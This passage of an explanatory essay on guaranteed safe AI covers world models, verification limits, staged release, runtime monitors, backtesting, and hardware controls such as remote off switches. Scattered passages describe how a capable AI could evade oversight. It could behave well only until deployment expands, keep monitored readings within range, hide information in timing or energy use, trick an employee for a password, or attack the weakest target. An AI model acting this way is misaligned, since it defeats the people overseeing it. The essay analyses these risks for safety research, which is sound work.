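| What the model allows patients to do | Largest dose provably safe |
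|---|---|
| Follow the advice exactly and take nothing else | 4 g |
| Take up to 1.25 times the dose, plus 1 g from other products | 2.4 g |
| Take up to twice the dose, plus 2 g from other products | 1 g |
| Take any amount | None |

If the drug does little good below 1.5 grams, the third model already rules out all useful advice. Under the fourth, the verifier can't even approve advice to take no painkiller, because the patient might take 5 grams anyway.

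One way to handle that last case is to count only the harm that the AI adds, as the sample specifications from Dalrymple and Ammann do. Under such a specification, an AI that says nothing is always safe.

If the model allows a wide enough set of behaviours, though, only silence passes verification. Suppose the model allows every possible pattern of response, where a pattern assigns an action to each message the AI could send and to silence. Then for any message, one of the allowed patterns is a patient who behaves safely after silence but takes an overdose after that message. The verifier has to consider this patient, so it rejects the message.

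This argument applies to any AI system that affects the world through people, not only to medical ones. If the model allows those people to respond in any way at all, inaction is the only policy the verifier can approve. To verify a more useful policy, the developer has to exclude some responses, and each exclusion is a claim about how people behave.

Some of these claims may be well supported. Suppose records show that at most one patient in 1,000 goes beyond the second row of the table, by taking more than 1.25 times the dose or more than a gram from other products. A recommendation of 2.4 grams then carries at most a one in 1,000 risk of exceeding the limit. Ammann thinks the approach can work in cases of this kind, because the behaviour of many people averages out, but considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

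However, the records come from patients who received certain messages, and the AI chooses the messages. If it is rewarded for patients' satisfaction, it may start using reassuring wording that leads more of them to take an extra tablet. The one-in-a-thousand limit would then fail for the same reason that a conformance bound can fail when the controller changes.

### Limiting how much the AI can convey

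Developers can also restrict the messages instead of the responses. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room to hide a harmful message.

Another commenter drew from this a possible over-approximation of human psychology, in which people are safe from manipulation by any message shorter than *N* bits. But the commenter noted that nobody knows a good value for *N*, which would probably depend on how quickly the bits arrive, and that the AI could also convey information through its response time or energy use.

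If the AI picks one of 16 standard doses, it conveys 4 bits. A page of free text can carry more than a thousand bits. The restriction might suit an AI that selects from a menu, but not one that talks with a patient. Medical questions also seldom have an answer that is provably the only correct one. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, though, Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits.

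Ammann doesn't think that guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She prefers narrow applications in fields that scientists understand well, and expects many of them together to have a wide reach. For climate science, epidemiology and macroeconomics, the British programme's 2026 thesis suggests that it may be necessary to verify that models are consistent instead of correct. Ammann presents this as a way to make scientific models easier to audit, which seems sensible. But a consistent model can still be wrong about the economy, so verifying consistency wouldn't supply the premise that a safety guarantee needs.

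Other work on formal methods also has narrower targets. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises an inquiry into whether these methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on, a task that doesn't require a model of society.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. This seems a fair criticism of the debate as a whole, although Hatfield-Dodds adds that the two arguments often come from different people. The commenter who raised psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Nobody in the exchange offered a figure, though one would help a lot in judging how much is lost by restricting the approach to narrow domains.

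### Does a dangerous plan show that a good model is possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably. If an AI system can do that, they argue, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

This is partly true. If nobody can predict how a stock market will respond to a long series of trades, an AI system can't count on a plan that depends on those responses. But a verifier that has to rule out harm needs a different kind of accuracy than an AI system that carries out a plan.

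To carry out a plan, the AI system has to be right about only one course of action, but a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. For example, a lorry driver can make a delivery by knowing one route through a city without low bridges. To certify that a navigation program will never send a lorry under a low bridge, you have to know about every bridge on any route the program might choose. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and the AI system needs accurate predictions for only one of them.

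The verifier only has to judge the plan that the AI system submits, not all these plans, which reduces the computation. But the model still has to cover all of them, because nobody knows in advance which one the system will submit. A system that searches for plans that pass will also tend to find those on which the model is wrong, so the model has to be pessimistic wherever it isn't accurate.

The two tasks also require very different levels of reliability. A plan to disable a power grid is alarming even if it fails one time in ten, but a world model with that error rate is far too unreliable to support a one-in-a-million guarantee.

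An AI system may not need an accurate model to carry out a dangerous plan. It could watch how people respond and adjust, just as the racing car could correct its steering after a faulty scan, or it could choose plans whose outcome hardly depends on people's responses. For example, cutting off a city's electricity does serious damage whatever the residents do. Helpful plans can depend more on people's responses, since the benefit of good medical advice depends on what the patient does with it.

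The argument also covers only harm that the AI system plans. The medical adviser that overlooks a cold remedy causes harm because it hasn't predicted the outcome, so its ability to cause that harm is no evidence that anyone could have modelled the outcome.

Even where a capable AI system has an accurate model, the model may exist only in its weights, in a form nobody can read. Developers could ask the system to write the model out, but the premise of the proof would then come from an untrusted system. So the argument shows, at most, that accurate predictions are possible along some plans.

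### Assumptions behind every safety method

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage. A pharmacist who read the painkiller model could notice that it has no variable for other medicines, but nobody could find such an omission by reading a neural network's weights.

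But different methods rest on different assumptions. The racing car proof depended on the sensor model being complete, whereas the results from the real corridor depended only on later conditions resembling the test. If real trials are possible, a developer who uses both methods is therefore better protected than one who uses only one.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from the same point that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure some specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That may well be right, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. Nobody may be able to guarantee some specifications, such as that an AI adviser will never harm anyone.

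Ammann quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who argues that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty. This slightly overstates the requirement, since an over-approximation only needs a set of possibilities that is wide enough. But the developer still needs some reason to believe that the set is wide enough, and in an open world that reason can't come from checking a complete list.

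### World models that agents learn and verify as they go

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that existing ways of combining learning with verification need strong assumptions, such as an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and that these assumptions fail in open-ended settings. Delgrange suggests that an AI agent should keep improving its world model while it works, rather than complete the model in advance, and that a verifier should track which parts of the model are trustworthy. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

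Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut it has seldom used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. In Delgrange's scheme, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because there is too little data about it.

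One way to do this is safe policy improvement, a form of worst-case planning. The agent keeps every world model that is plausible given its data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in all of them.

Suppose the robot's usual route leads to one collision in 10,000 trips, and it has used the shortcut 50 times without a collision. At 95% confidence, models that give the shortcut a collision rate of up to about 6% are still plausible, so the verifier rejects it. Showing that the shortcut is as safe as the usual route would take about 30,000 trips without a collision.

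The scheme therefore keeps the robot from relying on a model where data is scarce, which is one of the main ways learned models go wrong. Somebody still has to make those 30,000 trips before the shortcut is certified. In a warehouse, engineers could close the shortcut to workers and send the robot through, but nobody could test a new kind of medical advice that way.

Plentiful data can also mislead. If the robot makes all 30,000 trips at night and the forklifts run only by day, the shortcut will look safe unless time of day is among the variables. Delgrange wants the verifier to recalibrate the model as new observations arrive. That would help after the first close encounters with a forklift, but it might come too late to prevent the first collision.

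Current methods are also some way from this goal. According to Delgrange, safe policy improvement works mainly with fixed sets of recorded data and small state spaces. Recent work extends the theory to neural networks but doesn't yet offer a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

For entirely new situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write a new world model as a short program. Software called a model checker would test the program against a specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. When a corridor is blocked, the language model would revise the specification too.

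This makes the agent more adaptable, but a successful check shows less. If one AI system writes the world model, the specification and the plan, a successful check shows only that the three agree. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model during training when its programs pass. A program that leaves out forklifts is easier to prove safe, so this reward could favour optimistic models unless something else penalises poor predictions.

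The open problems Delgrange lists include inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as the model drifts. Ammann wants AI systems to help write world models but opposes fully automating the work, because the model would then inherit any mistakes or hidden aims of the AI that wrote it. Ammann also wants human experts to be able to audit the whole model. In an open-ended world, they would have to repeat the audit each time the model changed, and an agent that learns continuously might change it many times a day.

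## What can replace a hardware test when real trials are unsafe or impossible?

When the verified racing cars crashed, engineers could put them back at the start, find out what the model had left out and correct it. They can't test for some of the most important outcomes this way.

One reason real trials can be unsafe is that the harm may be irreversible. By the same arithmetic as for crash-free runs, ruling out a harm that happens once in *N* uses takes about 3*N* harm-free uses. If the harm does happen at that rate, a test that long will cause about three cases on average. That is acceptable when each case is a small car crashing in a corridor, but not when each is an epidemic.

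Other events happen only once. A government can't introduce its first AI adviser again under the same conditions to see whether the result changes. A trial can also change the world being modelled. If drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars, for example, the model may no longer fit even after a successful trial.

### Backtesting on records

Backtesting uses records from an earlier policy to check a model's predictions or to estimate how well a new policy would do (statisticians call this off-policy evaluation). It provides a test against real data without putting anyone at risk.

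Let *μ*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the old policy takes action *a* in situation *x*, and *π*(*a* | *x*) the same for the new policy. The records can reveal the new policy's value only if there is overlap:

*μ*(*a* | *x*) > 0 whenever *π*(*a* | *x*) > 0.

The old policy must sometimes have done whatever the new one would do. Without this overlap, the estimates are biased, according to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), and with weak overlap they are very noisy.

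Suppose a driver brakes late on 1% of approaches to a junction, and a new policy always brakes late. Of 10,000 recorded approaches, only about 100 are relevant to the new policy. If the driver never braked late, none would be relevant, and a world model could match all 10,000 records and still be wrong about late braking.

Long plans make this worse. If the old policy had an even chance of choosing the new policy's action at each step, only about one record in a million would match a full 20-step plan. A capable AI system might well propose actions that never occur in the records, which *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats as an even harder problem than limited overlap.

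Records also tend to contain little data where a safety engineer most needs it. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how companies should collect data for comparing recommendation systems. Favoring high-reward actions reduces noise but risks missing information about actions a new policy may take. Doctors and pilots likewise avoid actions they consider dangerous, so few records show what those actions lead to. The records may also omit the reasons for a choice. If doctors gave a high dose only to patients who looked strong and did not record that reason, the dose will look safer than it is.

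Backtesting can be a useful check before release. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests looking at the confidence interval for the new policy's value. A narrow interval above the old policy's value favours release, while a wide one means the data don't support a confident claim. But the interval doesn't account for people changing their behaviour in response to the new policy.

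### Staged release

A developer can also release an AI system in small, reversible steps and expand its use only if nothing goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a version in which the system runs for a fixed period, then shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes verification easier because the proof has to cover less time.

Each stage is a real trial, so it can reveal hazards that nobody put in the model. But approving the next stage requires extrapolation. Suppose an AI system controls home heaters that draw 2 kilowatts each, and a fault sometimes switches them all on at once. The electricity grid keeps 1 gigawatt in reserve. Stages with 1,000 and 100,000 homes would produce surges of 2 and 200 megawatts, which the reserve can cover, but a million homes would produce a surge of 2 gigawatts and cause a blackout.

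An engineer who counts only blackouts will see none until the last stage. Measuring the surges would show that they grow in proportion to the number of homes, and the engineer could then calculate that the reserve will run out at 500,000. Staged release therefore works best when the harm has a measurable precursor that grows gradually, though the engineer still needs at least a rough model to know what to measure.

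A staged rollout can also miss harms that appear slowly. If a harm takes two years to appear and each stage lasts three months, the developer could approve eight stages before seeing it. An AI system that can recognise an early stage might also behave well only until its use expands.

### Tests of separate parts

Engineers can often test a system's parts when they can't test the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, which calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million.

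But suppose one obstacle in 10,000 stands in fog too thick for either sensor to detect it. The car then misses at least one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. Each sensor could still have the miss rate measured in its own tests, so only testing both together would reveal the problem.

A similar gap appears when a monitor checks each moment of a journey but not the whole journey. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its travel budget. Three monitors that checked only local driving safety, such as the distance to other cars, detected none of these faults in 108 runs each, because the driving itself was safe. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the success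 rate from about 44% to 73%. It could do this because Tsai and Hariri had given it the locations of the checkpoints and restricted areas.

### Runtime monitoring and its two conditions

With the runtime monitoring that Ammann and Dalrymple plan, the developer doesn't have to show in advance that the model is always right, as long as the monitor detects the model's errors in time and a fallback takes over. The monitor can detect observations that contradict the model, or use a sensor to check one of the model's assumptions directly.

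Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as an example. The main system has to follow a full rulebook in a specified set of scenarios. Monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions that the main system's world model covers. If they predict that it will leave those conditions, a backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller set of core safety rules, and its own world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

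Monitoring prevents harm only if it detects a departure from the model before the harm occurs, while a safe fallback is still reachable.

The automatic brake on the wet road shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose its monitor checks only how quickly the car slows down. The monitor can detect the weak brakes before the car hits the wall, so the first condition holds. But it can detect them only once the car is braking, and the car starts braking 12 metres from the wall when it needs 12.5 metres to stop. The car has no stronger brake, so the second condition fails. A rain sensor would let the car slow down earlier, but only if someone had anticipated rain.

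Timing is often the hardest part. Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second, and noise puts one in ten outside the predicted range even when the model is right. To avoid constant false alarms, the engineer can require several abnormal readings in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose also that once the system really departs from the model, every reading is abnormal and harm follows at the third step.

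| Abnormal readings required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Steps left for the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 2 |
| 2 | 11 seconds | 1 |
| 3 | about 2 minutes | 0 |
| 5 | about 3 hours | none: harm came two steps earlier |

The monitor that needs five readings is the only one that most people could tolerate, and it acts too late to prevent the harm. If the fallback takes one step, the engineer can require two readings at most and has to accept a false alarm every 11 seconds. Taking readings more often helps only if the noise in successive readings is largely independent. A slower, more careful diagnosis has the same drawback. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that the delay may cause the collision the diagnosis is meant to prevent.

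Engineers can include the deadline in the proof. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the controller tracks how much longer its current safety certificate will hold and switches to the fallback once one sampling interval or less remains. If computing a new certificate takes up to 0.3 seconds and the interval is 0.1 seconds, the controller can safely start computing while more than 0.4 seconds remain. The theorem assumes that switching is instantaneous and that engineers have already verified the fallback.

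### How well monitors work on simulated robots

Experiments with robot policies suggest that late alarms are common. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used a language model to mark when each failure began, then measured the delay from that point to the alarm. One established detector was late on average in three of four settings, and in one of those three the average delay was 27% of the run's length.

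*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a timely alarm would have helped. It saved the state of a simulated robot every few steps, then restored each saved state and tried different responses from it. One policy had failed in 66 runs. In 14 of these, carrying on from at least one saved state would probably have succeeded. Adding a short scripted recovery, in which the robot paused and backed away before trying again, raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response was likely to work from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have helped.

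In cases where the robot could have succeeded by carrying on, the last point at which this was possible typically came at about step 44 of 220. Every monitor tested raised its alarm after that point in more than half of the cases where the two could be compared. But random alarms were also too late about 73% of the time for the same type of policy, so the monitors' lateness partly reflects how early these robots got into trouble.

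Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also considered the harm from false alarms when a robot stops and starts again after every alarm. Even with a detector that spotted every failure immediately, the resets would do more harm than good if false alarms occurred in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of otherwise successful runs. One real monitor had a false alarm rate of about 7%. These figures depend on the penalties the researchers assumed, and every failure in the study was a robot running out of time.

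A more serious failure justifies more false alarms, but serious failures are often rare. Suppose a failure occurs on one trip in a million and is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. A monitor that catches every such failure is then worth having only if it raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of trips.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that the monitor and the fallback can also fail together because of faults in shared sensors, models or timing, and recommends testing them together as well as separately. If a dirty camera hides an obstacle from the monitor, a fallback that uses the same camera may steer into the obstacle.

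Many harms that a general AI system could cause don't meet one of the two conditions. Copying a password takes a moment and may change nothing that the monitor observes. If a dangerous pathogen escapes, a monitor may detect it immediately, but there is no safe state to return to. A capable AI system that knows what the monitor checks could also keep every monitored quantity within its predicted range. Developers can sometimes gain time by delaying the system's actions. For example, if a bank holds every transfer for a day, the monitor has a day to flag a suspicious one.

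### Certificates that abstain

A more cautious design uses a world model only where there is evidence that it is accurate. In *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), a planner uses a world model to advise an ordinary learned controller. A certificate divides the model's one-step prediction error by the natural variation in the data. For a task with two possible actions, the advice gets full weight if this ratio is at most 0.35 and none if it is 0.7 or more.

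On Pendulum, a standard task in which a controller swings a rod upright, the certificate abstained on all ten seeds (training runs with different random starting values). In earlier development runs, forcing the planner to act lowered the return, or total reward, by about 4% under normal conditions (54 points below the controller's score of about −1,278 on its own) and by about 3% with a heavier, longer rod (34 points below about −1,235).

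Zhang and colleagues conclude that certified abstention made the world model safe to deploy, but their results only weakly support this. A fixed rule disables the model in any task with more than two actions, and their version of Pendulum has five. They trained no model for Pendulum in the final runs, so there were no prediction errors to check with the certificate. On the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the certificate allowed the model's advice on seven of ten seeds, but a separate safeguard prevented that advice from ever changing the controller's action.

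The certificate is also fixed early in training, so it can't be adjusted if conditions change during use. When it abstains, control returns to the original controller, which may itself be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only that the advice won't change what this controller does.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, where a transition is a step from one state to another after a given action. The agent's world model is implicit in its choices, so they infer each transition's probability from those choices.

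The method resembles offering bets on a biased coin. Suppose we ask an agent whether it would rather aim for exactly 30 heads in 100 tosses or exactly 31, then 31 or 32, and so on. The point where its preference switches indicates what probability of heads its choices imply. Let *P* be the true probability and *n* the number of tosses. If the agent's chance of success on such goals is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, the estimate is off by at most

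1/[2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)] + *δP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2*δ*).

With *n* = 100, *δ* = 0.01 and *P* = 0.5, this is about 0.8 percentage points. The errors can add up, so the predicted success rate of a plan with 20 such transitions could be off by up to 15 points.

In a simulated maze, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck when its targets were at uncertified ones. Certification can therefore show where a planner may rely on the agent's model.

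However, the method needs the true probability of each transition, or a trusted estimate, to decide whether to certify it, so it works only where engineers already have a simulator, good records or a way to run tests. Lu and colleagues describe the result as a "scoped" audit and make no claim about uncertified transitions, which would include any irreversible step that nobody can try. An accurate model also doesn't make an agent safe, because the agent can use it to cause harm.

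### Restricting the guarantee to narrow domains

Developers can also keep the strong guarantee but claim it only for domains where they can test the model thoroughly, or where the model is nearly identical to the system.

Software comes closest to the second case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, translating programs from one language to another, such as from C to Rust. The verifier has to prove that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one has no security flaws of specified kinds. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, because the language's written rules cover the rest. Engineers can also run both programs on millions of inputs without endangering anyone. But a faithful translation preserves the original's mistakes, so a translated payroll program will underpay people if the original did.

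Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting access to hardware, with login systems that provably admit nobody without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places, stop after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Engineers can test such devices by attacking samples in a laboratory. A model matches a physical device less closely than it matches software, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proposal therefore includes sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys.

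With a bounded physical plant, engineers can sometimes keep the system within the range where the model is accurate. For example, they can test a pump on a bench at every pressure up to some limit, then fit a relief valve that opens at that limit. The proof then depends on the valve, which they can also test, rather than on a prediction of how high the pressure might go.

ARIA has moved in this direction partly because feedback is much faster in information technology. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. Ammann's programme at ARIA is also backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

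Such proofs can protect against a general AI system without a model of how that system behaves. If a firewall handles every possible input correctly, it will also handle whatever an AI system sends, however capable the system. Allowing any behaviour is a practical way to model a firewall's attacker, although it made a useful medical adviser impossible to verify.

However, the protection covers only the attacks considered in the proof. A login system that admits only users with credentials will still admit an AI system that has tricked an employee into revealing a password. A chip that works only in one building will still run a dangerous program there, and a remote off switch helps only if somebody uses it in time. These proofs also don't cover harm through authorised channels, such as bad advice to a government or a persuasive message to a voter.

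An attacker can also choose the weakest target. If a country verifies the software at 99 of its 100 water companies, an AI system can attack the last one. The other 99 would still be much harder to break into, so the attack would probably affect far fewer people.
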